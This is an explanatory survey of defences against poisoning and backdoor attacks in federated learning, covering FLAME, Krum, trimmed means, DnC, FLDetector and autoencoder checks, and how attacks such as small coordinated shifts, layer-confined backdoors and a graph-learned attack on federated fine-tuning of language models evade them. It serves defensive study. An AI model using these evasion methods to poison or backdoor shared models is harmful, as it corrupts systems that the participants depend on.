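In FLAME, the server computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients. It then runs HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients, so there can only be one, and the server discards everything outside it. The method does not need clean data on the server or a fixed threshold for the cosine.

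Some earlier defences split updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat this by having a few clients send random updates as decoys. The decoys form the smaller cluster, and the poisoned updates stay in the larger one with the honest updates. A two-way split also discards honest updates when no attacker is present.

Cosine similarity also depends on whether the check compares updates or complete models. *FLAME* describes comparing updates in its text, but its printed algorithm compares complete local models, which all contain the same starting point. If the toy model starts at $(60, 80)$, the honest update $(3, 4)$ and the poisoned update $(-3, 4)$ produce models with a cosine similarity of 0.999, although the cosine similarity of the updates is only 0.28.

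After clustering, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them, and adds random noise to the new model to try to erase any backdoor that the clustering missed. In a test on traffic from internet-connected household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, removing the backdoor with noise alone took enough noise to cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the noise works for linear models, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

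Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack designed to get past the clustering. Malicious clients varied how much poisoned data they trained on, which filled the gap between the honest updates and the heavily poisoned ones. With clustering alone, the attack success rate was 100%. None of the rejected updates was malicious, and only a third of the accepted ones were honest. The complete defence lowered the success rate to 0%, although the clustering was hardly better at identifying malicious clients. Their explanation is that a poisoned update close to the honest ones has a weaker effect, which the noise can then remove.

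This result is good for FLAME but poor for cosine clustering as a way of identifying attackers. Even when the clustering works, it rejects many honest updates. In the Reddit test, every accepted update was honest, but so were nearly four in five of the rejected ones. Because the cluster needs to contain only slightly more than half of the clients, FLAME can discard almost half of the honest updates in a round without an attacker.

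### Changes confined to a few layers

A neural network consists of layers, and a cosine over the whole update combines all of them. Write $s$ for one layer's share of the update's squared length. If an attacker copies the honest update everywhere else but replaces that layer's part with an equally long vector at right angles to it, then

$$\cos(u, h) = 1 - s$$

A cosine check on the whole update can miss an attack on one layer. Suppose that layer holds a share $s$ of the update's squared length. If the attacker replaces the layer's part with an orthogonal vector of the same length, the cosine between the original and altered updates is $1 - s$. If the attacker reverses the layer's part, the cosine is $1 - 2s$. For a layer with 5% of the squared length, these cosines are 0.95 and 0.90. Either would pass almost any threshold that honest clients could meet, even though the cosine for that layer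 alone is 0 or −1.

Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack of this kind in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*. Their malicious clients identify the layers on which the backdoor depends most, change only those, and keep the other layers close to an average of honestly trained models. The experiments had 100 clients with uneven data, ten of them malicious, and the server selected ten clients in each round. They used two large networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10 and a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

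Besides FLTrust and FLAME, the study covered three aggregation rules. The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean leaves out its highest and lowest values before averaging. Multi-Krum averages the updates that are closest to the others. The attack success rates, each from the attack's best run, were:

| Defence | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
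| Plain averaging | 96.7% | 96.0% | 99.96% |
| Median | 93.3% | 94.9% | not reported |
| Trimmed mean | 95.6% | 94.0% | not reported |
| Multi-Krum | 92.0% | 88.1% | 75.3% |
| FLTrust | 95.9% | 71.5% | 96.9% |
| FLAME | 97.0% | 93.0% | 66.3% |

Confining the change made the attack much more effective against FLAME, where an ordinary backdoor attack that trained on triggered images succeeded only 7.2% of the time on ResNet-18. It made less difference against FLTrust, where the ordinary attack already succeeded 75.8% of the time.

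FLAME accepted 89.5% to 97% of the poisoned updates in this study, but only 56% to 59% of the honest ones. In a typical round, with nine honest clients and one malicious client, it kept about five honest updates and nearly always the poisoned one. That total of about six is the smallest cluster FLAME allows for ten clients. The poisoned update was more typical than many honest updates, so the clustering mostly discarded updates from clients with unusual data.

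A claim that an attack defeats FLAME also depends on how the researchers implemented FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier paper whose researchers made such a claim after implementing only the clustering, and later corrected the claim. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their own adaptive test, the clustering failed, but clipping and noise still removed the backdoor.

### Testing layers and signs

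The obvious remedy is to compute a separate cosine for each layer, or for the layers where an attack is most likely to show. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, give a reason to choose the last one. For each class $i$, a classifier's training error reaches the last layer through

$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the class, and $y_i$ is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model correctly gives a picture of a 1 a probability of 0.9 for "1" and 0.05 for "7". With the correct label, $\delta$ is −0.1 for "1" and 0.05 for "7". If a malicious client relabels the picture as a 7, the values become 0.9 and −0.95. Both change sign and become much larger, and they directly determine the gradients of the last layer's parameters for those two classes. Earlier layers mostly detect features that many classes share, so a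 comparison of the whole update dilutes the difference.

The argument is weaker for backdoors. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer note that a malicious client also trains on correctly labelled pictures without the trigger, and these partly mask the effect of the relabelled ones. A check limited to the last layer would also miss a backdoor in an earlier layer.

*GShield* uses the last layer's gradients and learns the normal range of cosine similarities during the first 5 to 15 rounds. The method assumes that no attacker takes part in those rounds. Afterwards, the server rejects any client whose similarity is too far above or below the average.

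The GShield experiments covered only label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel one class as another, and these clients joined after an initial period of attack-free rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, with 25% of clients malicious and five attack-free rounds, the model trained with GShield correctly classified 92% of examples from the attacked class, compared with 81% to 89% for four other defences. After 15 attack-free rounds, GShield's lead over the best of them was only 0.3 percentage points. An attacker who joined at the beginning could influence what the server learned to treat as normal.

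Testing every layer would avoid guessing which one the attacker changes, but it would produce more false positives. If a network has 20 layers and each test wrongly rejects 1% of honest updates, independently of the others, then $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of honest updates fail at least one test. The server can use looser thresholds to compensate, but then the attacker can change each layer more without failing a test.

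Comparing the signs of an update's entries can detect another kind of change that barely affects cosine similarity. Suppose an honest update has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 0.1. Reversing the signs of all the small entries leaves only one of the 101 signs unchanged, but the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.98 because the large entry dominates the calculation.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, propose AlignIns, a defence that checks each update's signs and its cosine with the current model's parameters. For the sign check, the server finds the sign that most clients' updates share for each parameter, then counts how many of the largest 30% of entries in each update match it. The server rejects updates with unusually high or low values on either measure and clips the rest to their median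 length.

The sign test worked well on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 images, where it lowered the attack success rate to 2.9% without any help. Uneven data changed the results considerably:

| Parts of AlignIns in use, uneven data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Signs only | 94.1% |
| Cosine only | 77.6% |
| Signs and cosine | 47.0% |
| Signs, cosine and clipping | 1.7% |

The signs and the cosine evidently provide different information, since together they did better than either alone. But the backdoor still succeeded nearly half the time until Xu and colleagues added clipping. Counting only the largest entries did not steadily improve the results as the server ignored more small ones. The backdoor success rate was 61.8% when the server counted the largest 70% of entries and 77.9% when it counted the largest 50%.

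AlignIns may also reject many honest clients. By default, it allows each measure to differ from the median by up to one standard deviation. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, each test would reject about 32% of honest updates in a round without attackers. Even so, ordinary accuracy on uneven data was 82.9%, so the lost updates did not prevent the model from learning. An earlier sign-based defence, RLR, reverses the model's movement on parameters where too few clients agree on the sign. In a test with 100 clients and uneven data, it reached 41.6% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for AlignIns.

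Counting signs across the whole model can still miss changes to a small layer. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, but with ten classes only about 5,000 of them are in the last layer. AlignIns would count about 3.3 million signs, so reversing every sign in the last layer would change the agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points. The server would have to count signs within each layer to notice. Foroughi and colleagues did not test their attack against any defence that examines signs or compares layers separately, so how much such a defence would recover is unknown.

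## Checks against the other updates and against a client's own past

The distance between two updates depends on both their lengths and their directions, so a server that measures distances can find updates that are far from the rest because of either one. It can also compare updates one parameter at a time, or compare a client's update with a prediction based on that client's earlier updates.

If nine honest clients send $(3, 4)$ and an attacker sends $(-3, 4)$, the best-known rules of this kind return exactly $(3, 4)$. They work less well when the honest clients' updates differ.

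### Keeping the update with the closest neighbours

A server could pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands one malicious client but not two. Suppose eight honest clients send $(3, 4)$, one malicious client sends $(-597, 4)$, and a second malicious client sends $(-63.67, 4)$, which is the average of all ten updates. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the second malicious client's update.

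Their alternative is Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It counts only near neighbours. If the server expects at most $m$ malicious clients among $n$, it gives each update $u_i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - m - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$, and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, each honest update has six neighbours at distance zero, so an honest update wins. Krum assumes that $2m + 2 < n$, which allows up to 23 malicious clients among 50.

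Krum keeps a single update, so the model learns from only one client's data in each round. When data differs across clients, that client may be quite unlike the others. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so fewer are discarded.

### The median and the trimmed mean

With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle one of the $n$ values that the clients sent for each parameter $j$. For the trimmed mean, it sorts the values so that $u_{(1)j} \le \dots \le u_{(n)j}$, drops the $m$ lowest and the $m$ highest, and averages the rest:

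$$\text{TrimmedMean}_j = \frac{1}{n - 2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} u_{(i)j}$$

Both rules assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

A one-parameter example shows what these rules do when honest clients disagree. Seven honest clients send −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the honest average is 0. Two malicious clients then send either 100 or 2.

| Rule | Result if both send 100 | Result if both send 2 |
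|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.2 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 0.8 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Krum | −1, 0 or 1 (a tie) | 2 |

When the attackers send 100, the mean falls far outside the honest range, while the other three rules stay well inside it. When they send 2, the mean does best. Trimming removes −3 and −2 from the bottom but only the 3 and one of the 2s from the top, so the remaining values skew high. Krum does worst because three clients now send exactly 2, which gives them very close neighbours.

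### A shift small enough to pass

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) turned this weakness into an attack. The malicious clients all send the same update, which differs from the honest average by $z$ standard deviations in every parameter. Baruch et al. calculate the largest $z$ at which the malicious value can still become the median.

Its worked case has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious and all sending the same value. If two honest values lie even further out, then 26 of the 50 values are at or beyond the malicious value, which makes it the median. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, two of the 26 (7.7%) should lie more than about 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers can therefore shift their value by about 1.4 standard deviations.

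The February 2019 version gives 1.75 instead, because it divides the two clients by all 50. One of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, divides by only the honest clients, which leads to 1.43. This seems right, since the malicious values do not follow the honest distribution. At 1.75, only one of the 26 honest values would lie further out on average, and the attackers need two.

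At a shift of 1.43, an average of two honest values lie further out than the malicious value. On parameters where fewer do, the median ends up slightly below the malicious value but still near the top of the honest range. Enormous malicious values would move the median a little more, but an update with the small shift can also pass rules that measure distance.

This may seem surprising, because a shift in every parameter adds up. Suppose the model has $d$ parameters, and that honest values vary independently in each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift then has length $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$. But an honest update typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the honest average too, because its random deviations also add up. The typical squared distances are:

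- $2\sigma^2 d$ between two honest updates, since both deviate from the average;
- $(1 + z^2)\sigma^2 d$ between a malicious update and an honest one;
- 0 between two malicious updates.

At $z = 1$, a malicious update is no further from the honest updates than they are from each other. With 12 malicious clients among 51, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 37 nearest neighbours, and the server picks the update with the lowest total. The total for an honest update is about $74\sigma^2 d$. The total for a malicious update is only $52\sigma^2 d$, because 11 of its 37 neighbours are identical copies, so the server picks a malicious one.

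Averaging the 39 honest updates, however, shrinks their scatter to $\sigma\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{39}$, or about $0.16\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while the average of the 12 malicious shifts is still $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ long. Repeating the shift every round makes it accumulate, as in PoisonedFL.

Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The percentage losses they report for each rule imply roughly these accuracies:

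| Rule | Loss of accuracy, relative to 59.6% | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The mean did best and Krum did worst, as in the example with seven honest clients. Under Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

Bulyan, the remaining rule in the table, addresses a different problem with Krum. Krum measures only total distance, so an attacker can concentrate all of the tolerated deviation in one parameter. In a model with a million parameters, a deviation of length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ could then shift that parameter by 1,000 standard deviations. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2m$ updates and then takes their trimmed mean, which removes isolated extreme values. It assumes that fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious. With 12 malicious clients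 among 51, it selects 27 updates, 12 of which (44%) could be malicious.

A backdoor needed even smaller deviations from the honest average. With 24% of clients malicious and every parameter of their updates within 0.2 standard deviations of that average, a pixel pattern triggered the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model 80.7% of the time under the trimmed mean, 84.3% under Bulyan and 95.1% under Krum. Under the mean it worked only 7.3% of the time, because averaging diluted the malicious updates. The mean is still unsafe, because a single client can control it completely. In another test, on MNIST, a stronger version of the attack also gave the backdoor a 100% success rate under the mean.

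The calculation only partly explains the experiments. For 12 malicious clients among 51, the corrected formula allows a shift of only 0.36 standard deviations, but the tests that lowered accuracy used 1 or 1.5. The malicious values were therefore usually not the median, and much of the damage probably came from the lopsided trimming described above. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the paper does not say whether the attackers in the experiments could read the honest clients' data. In principle they do not need to, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own clients' data if it is representative.

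### What the proofs guarantee

Krum has a proof, so how can it fail so badly? One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the attack amounted to a tautology, showing that defences do not work where their assumptions do not hold. The assumptions are indeed demanding. Write $g$ for the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from $g$ as long as

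$$\eta \cdot \sigma\sqrt{d} < \|g\|$$

where the factor $\eta$ depends on the numbers of honest and malicious clients. For 12 malicious clients among 51, their formula gives $\eta \approx 23.5$. The honest scatter must then be less than about 4% of the gradient's length. Even with no malicious clients, $\eta$ is about 10. A client can reduce its scatter by computing the gradient from more examples, but reducing it by a factor of 23.5 takes about 550 times as many. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training converges, because the true gradient shrinks while the scatter need not.

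The reviewer's objection is logically fair, but Baruch and colleagues showed that the assumption fails for ordinary small models even when every client has the same kind of data. The abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack works if the variance between clients' gradients is high enough.

For the median and the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives guarantees that depend on how much data each client has. If each of the $n$ clients has $k$ examples from the same distribution, the trimmed mean leads to a model whose error is of order

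$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 20% of clients malicious, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.01. With 10,000 clients they are 0.02 and 0.001. Recruiting more clients therefore does not reduce the attackers' contribution if their share stays the same. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this order when the error function is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere), which again excludes neural networks. Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, improved the part that depends on the number of parameters, again for strongly convex errors.

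Uneven data adds a term that more examples do not remove. A common way to state the guarantee is to compare the server's result $F$ with the average honest update $\bar{u}$:

$$\|F - \bar{u}\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|u_i - \bar{u}\|^2$$

The sum measures how much the honest clients disagree, and $\kappa$ depends on the rule and the share of malicious clients. Disagreement that comes only from random sampling shrinks as each client uses more data, but if the clients' data distributions differ, part of it remains however many examples they use. In that case, theorems of this type guarantee only that training gets within a certain distance of a solution, and that distance grows with the remaining disagreement.

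No aggregation rule can avoid the problem. Suppose eight clients send 0 for some parameter and two send 1, and up to two of the ten may be malicious. If the two who sent 1 are malicious, all the honest clients agree on 0, and the inequality requires the server to return 0. But those two could instead be honest clients with unusual data, and two of the clients who sent 0 could be malicious. The honest average would then be 2/8, or 0.25, and returning 0 would be wrong. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. By the same argument, for $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, $\kappa$ is at least $m/(n - 2m)$, which is 1/3 here and 12 with 24 malicious clients among 50.

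Khan and colleagues measured how much uneven data across clients weakens the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious, an untargeted attack reduced accuracy from 88% to 80% when clients' data differed moderately. When it differed strongly, accuracy fell from 86% to 59%, and a more carefully tuned attack reduced it to 51%. The damage also depended on how the images were divided among clients. One common method puts each client in a group whose members have very similar data, although the groups differ. With that method, the attack reduced accuracy only from 84% to 75% even when the data was highly uneven, presumably because an honest client with close counterparts is easier to tell from an attacker.

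### Looking for the direction of greatest disagreement

Since the small shift hides in every parameter separately, a server might find it by considering the parameters together. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed a defence called DnC (for "divide and conquer") in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. The server subtracts the average update $\bar{u}$ from every update and finds the direction $v$, of length 1, along which the results vary most. It then scores each client by its squared deviation in that direction:

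$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_i \big((u_i - \bar{u})\cdot v\big)^2, \qquad s_i = \big((u_i - \bar{u})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method is called spectral filtering because $v$ comes from a singular value decomposition of the updates. DnC requires an upper limit $m$ on the number of malicious clients, who must be a minority. In each pass, the server looks at a random subset of the parameters and removes the $c \cdot m$ highest-scoring updates, where $c$ is a setting. It then averages the updates that it didn't remove in any pass. With $c = 1$ and $m$ set to 20% of clients, the server discards at least a fifth of the honest updates in a round without an attacker.

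In theory, DnC should work well against the small shift. If 20% of clients send the honest average plus a shift of length $L$, the overall average moves $0.2L$ towards them. The malicious updates then lie $0.8L$ from the overall average and the honest ones lie $0.2L$ away on the other side, so the malicious scores are about 16 times as high. Random variation among honest updates barely affects this difference, because it is spread over all directions and contributes only about $\sigma$ along any one of them, while the shift is $1{,}000\sigma$ for $z = 1$ and a million parameters. Uneven data is more of a problem, because if some honest clients mostly have pictures of one class, their updates also share a direction, and the server may find that one instead.

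In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared DnC with the other rules on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 clients, a tenth of whom took part in each round. Under the small-shift attack, the error rate was 48.8% with DnC, 68.0% with plain averaging, 73.0% with the trimmed mean, 73.6% with the median and 83.5% with Multi-Krum. DnC was clearly better than the older rules but far from sufficient, as several other defences kept the error below 15%. On MNIST, the attack did little damage under any of these rules, with error rates of 3.6% to 5.5%.

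### Predicting a client's next update

All the rules above start afresh in each round. *FLDetector* (2022) instead uses a client's previous update to predict its next one. The prediction relies on the fact that a gradient changes in a regular way as the model moves. If $g_{t-1}^k$ is the gradient that client $k$ sent in the last round, and the model has since moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the server predicts

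$$\hat{g}_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_t$ describes the curvature of the error function, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. Calculating it exactly would be too expensive, so the server estimates its effect from changes in the model and the updates over recent rounds, using a standard method called L-BFGS.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and a client's error is $(w - 5)^2$. The gradient is $2(w - 5)$, so the curvature is 2. At $w = 1$ an honest client sends −8. If the model moves to $w = 2$, the server predicts $-8 + 2 \times 1 = -6$, which is what the honest client sends. A malicious client that reverses its gradients sends 8 and then 6. The server predicts $8 + 2 \times 1 = 10$ for the second gradient, so the prediction is off by 4.

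The server measures the distance between each client's update and the prediction for it, rescales these errors so that they add up to 1 across clients, and averages each client's result over recent rounds to get its "suspicious score". The server then uses a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher average score and restarts training without it. *FLDetector* proves that malicious clients have higher expected scores, but only for the case where they reverse their updates and all clients have evenly distributed data.

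Another weakness is that the prediction starts from the client's previous update. A malicious client wrote that update too, so it can send harmful updates every round and still be consistent with its own history. An honest client's gradients may be hard to predict if it trains for several passes before replying or uses a different sample of its data each time.

Other defences use more of a client's history. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta and colleagues, 2022) combines a client's recent gradients with its longer record, and reports detecting malicious clients even when they make up 47.5% of the total. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues) looks for anomalies in the time series of clients' successive models. Its method is designed for cases in which malicious clients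 far outnumber honest ones, where any rule that relies on an honest majority would fail.

### FLDetector under new tests

Khan and colleagues re-tested FLDetector with 20% of clients malicious, after making small changes to the clients' images or labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it made no mistakes. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits split by writer, it missed every malicious client and rejected no honest ones. The result was the same whether clients sent single gradients or trained for longer.

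Uneven data, which Khan and colleagues blame for the failure, probably isn't the whole explanation, because the original *FLDetector* experiments also used FEMNIST and missed no attackers. The small changes to the data are one difference between the tests, but they alone seem unlikely to turn perfect detection into complete failure. The statistical test may be part of the reason, because a modest change in the scores could make it find only one group. The server would then remove nobody, which would produce the same combination of no false positives and no detections.

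*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients, and likewise attributed this to uneven data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reported that existing detection methods often mistake honest clients for malicious ones, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks happen together.

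Khan and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack. Each malicious client stays close to the server's prediction for it, deviating by about as much as the prediction is typically wrong. They tried four datasets, four shares of malicious clients and two training methods. Their text says that FLDetector missed some malicious clients in all settings but one, although their table shows two exceptions among the 32, both on CIFAR-10. In 20 settings it missed all of them. With 20% of clients malicious, the results were:

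| Dataset | Single gradients: malicious missed | Single gradients: honest rejected | Longer local training: malicious missed | Longer local training: honest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST with single gradients, FLDetector was worse than no check. It kept all 20 malicious clients and removed 36 of the 80 honest ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%. The perfect result on the same dataset had depended on attackers who didn't know about the check.

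Like the sign check against PoisonedFL, FLDetector needs clients that take part regularly, so Khan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for phones. Zhao and colleagues tested it with a tenth of clients taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.8% under the small-shift attack, much lower than with DnC, but 90%, the same as guessing, when malicious clients sent random updates. Gaps in the clients' histories may explain the large difference.

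### Attackers that learn from honest updates

The small shift uses only the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. An attacker can use more information than that. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, BAPerturb, estimates the boundary of the region in which a defence accepts updates. It starts from updates inside that region and changes their direction slightly, so that the effect accumulates over many rounds. In the same tests with 1,000 clients, the error rates were:

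| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.4% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 13.5% | 45.6% |
| Median | 38.2% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.9% | 90.0% |
| DnC | 49.3% | 84.6% |
| FLDetector | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| FLAME | 1.7% | 17.9% |

The damage on MNIST is especially notable because the small shift had barely affected it. Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against the small shift on CIFAR-10 but much better against BAPerturb, so the ranking of these rules evidently depends on the attack. FLAME withstood BAPerturb on both datasets, but an older attack in the same comparison raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 to 76.5%.

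*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who trains a neural network on honest updates. The network learns how features of those updates vary together, and the attacker uses it to produce malicious updates with a similar structure. In the experiments, clients jointly adapt a language model to a new task by training a small set of added parameters, which requires sending much less data than updating the whole model.

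Cai and colleagues tested the attack on three language models, DistilBERT, Pythia and Qwen2.5, sorting news articles and questions by topic. It reduced the accuracy of the shared model by up to 26%, and the average accuracy of the clients' own models by up to 22%. It did more damage than the earlier attacks they compared it with, and its updates resembled honest ones more closely in both distance and cosine similarity, so they were hard to detect with checks based on either measure.

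The attacker needs to read the updates of some honest clients and the combined update that the server sends to everyone. Encrypting each client's connection to the server would make the individual updates harder to obtain, though an attacker with enough clients of its own could train some of them honestly and learn from their updates. The distance and cosine checks in these tests compare whole updates, and the attack explicitly limits both quantities, so its success against them is only weak evidence that it would evade a check that measures something else.

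## Learned checks that compress the update

Distance and cosine similarity each reduce a comparison between two updates to one number, so an attacker can keep both within the range seen in honest updates and still alter the update in many ways. Honest updates may have structure that these measures miss, such as parameters that usually rise and fall together. A neural network can learn such patterns from honest updates, and the server can then look for updates that break them.

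### Compressing and rebuilding

Most checks of this kind use an autoencoder, which is a neural network in two halves. The encoder $E$ compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the input from the code. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network has to learn what its training examples have in common. The server uses it as follows:

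1. It collects updates that it believes to be honest.
2. It trains the autoencoder on them, adjusting both halves to make the average rebuilding error $\|u - D(E(u))\|^2$ as small as possible.
3. It passes each new update through the autoencoder and measures the error.
4. It rejects updates whose error exceeds a threshold.

In the toy example, an autoencoder could compress two parameters into one number. Since the honest updates are all $(3, 4)$, a good linear encoder measures how far an update extends in that direction, which is $0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$. The honest update gets the code 5, and the decoder rebuilds it perfectly. The poisoned update $(-3, 4)$ gets the code 1.4, which the decoder turns into $(0.84, 1.12)$. The error is 4.8, so the server would reject the update.

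But the same autoencoder also rebuilds $(30, 40)$ and $(-3, -4)$ perfectly, although one is ten times too long and the other is the honest update reversed. A non-linear autoencoder may rebuild such updates less accurately, because it never trained on codes like theirs, but this is not guaranteed. A careful server would therefore also check the code or the length.

### The first autoencoder checks

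*Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) proposed using an autoencoder to find abnormal client updates. Some of the same researchers developed the idea further in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). In their method, the server trains a model by itself on test data and saves the weights produced along the way as honest examples. It then trains a variational autoencoder to compress a random sample of the parameters into 100 numbers.

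A variational autoencoder gives each input a small region of codes instead of a single point. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from a random draw. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, and the second term measures how far the distribution of codes for $x$ is from a standard normal distribution. That term keeps the codes of honest updates close together, which makes it harder for the network to simply memorise its examples.

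Li and colleagues tested attacks that added noise, reversed signs or planted a backdoor, and report F1 scores from 0.87 to 1.00. The F1 score combines the share of malicious clients that a check catches with the share of its rejections that are correct, and 1 means no mistakes. For example, if 30 of 100 clients were malicious, a check that missed four of them and wrongly rejected four honest clients would score 0.87.

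Their threshold is the average error of the updates in the round, so the server does not have to choose a value in advance. If 80 honest updates have an error of 1 and 20 malicious ones have an error of 5, the average is 1.8, which separates the two groups. Without an attacker, though, the server still rejects honest updates with above-average errors, which is about half of them if the errors are spread symmetrically. The F1 score does not measure this problem, because it is only informative when there are attackers to catch.

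The average is also easy to manipulate. If one of the 20 malicious clients sends an update with an error of 1,000, the average rises to 11.75, and the server rejects that client but accepts the other 19 malicious clients.

In *FREPD*, Gu, He and colleagues (2021) instead classify an update by how probable its rebuilding error is. They tested the method against Byzantine and backdoor attacks on even and uneven data, and describe the results as competitive with existing aggregation rules. *Detecting Malicious Model Updates from Federated Learning on Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Gu and Yang, 2021) uses a variant that takes extra information about each input. For instance, if a server supplied the round number, the network could learn that an update normal in round 5 would be strange in round 500. It would still need honest examples from both stages of training.

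### Where the honest examples come from

Li and colleagues' approach keeps attackers out of the autoencoder's training data, but it requires the server to have data similar to the clients'. FLTrust has the same requirement, and it failed when most of the server's examples came from one class. An autoencoder could fail similarly, since a model trained centrally on mixed data may never produce weights like those of a client with only two classes.

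The encoder's training examples also become outdated. If the honest updates in the toy model turn from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$ later in training, the old encoder gives them the code 0, and the rebuilding error is 5, their entire length. A server with a fixed threshold below 5 would then reject every honest client.

The server can avoid stale examples by training on the updates that clients have just sent, but some of these may be poisoned. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, malicious clients all add the same small shift to their updates. If 20 of 100 clients shift each of a million parameters by one standard deviation, the updates vary most along that shift, which is why DnC can find it. A linear autoencoder trained on all 100 updates would use part of its code for that direction and rebuild the malicious updates almost perfectly. The honest updates would have larger errors because their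 random variation is much harder to compress. A server that rejected large errors would therefore keep the attackers and reject honest clients, even though the codes would clearly show two groups.

*FLGuard* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) also trains an encoder on recent updates, but looks for groups in the resulting representation instead of measuring reconstruction error. It uses contrastive learning, which teaches the encoder to place two altered copies of the same update close together and copies of different updates far apart. Each copy is made by adding a little random noise to a tenth of the update's entries. The training needs no labels or clean data.

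FLGuard first makes two reduced versions of each update, each with 3,072 parameters. One keeps the parameters that vary most between clients, and the other keeps a random selection. Each version has its own encoder. The server compresses each encoder's output to two numbers per client, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger cluster as honest. It accepts only clients that are in the larger cluster for both versions.

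Lee and colleagues note that an encoder trained on early rounds may not work well later, so the server trains new encoders every few rounds. With an interval of five rounds, it does this 300 times in 1,500 rounds. Training took 22 seconds on a graphics processor for one dataset, and the server can do it while waiting for clients to reply.

The FLGuard experiments made 20% of clients malicious and covered only untargeted attacks. One attack pushed the malicious updates away from the honest average while limiting their distance from the honest updates. On FEMNIST, it reduced accuracy to between 5% and 8% under DnC, FLTrust and another defence, SignGuard, compared with 82.6% under FLGuard. Across all the attacks on that dataset, accuracy under FLGuard averaged 83.6% and varied very little.

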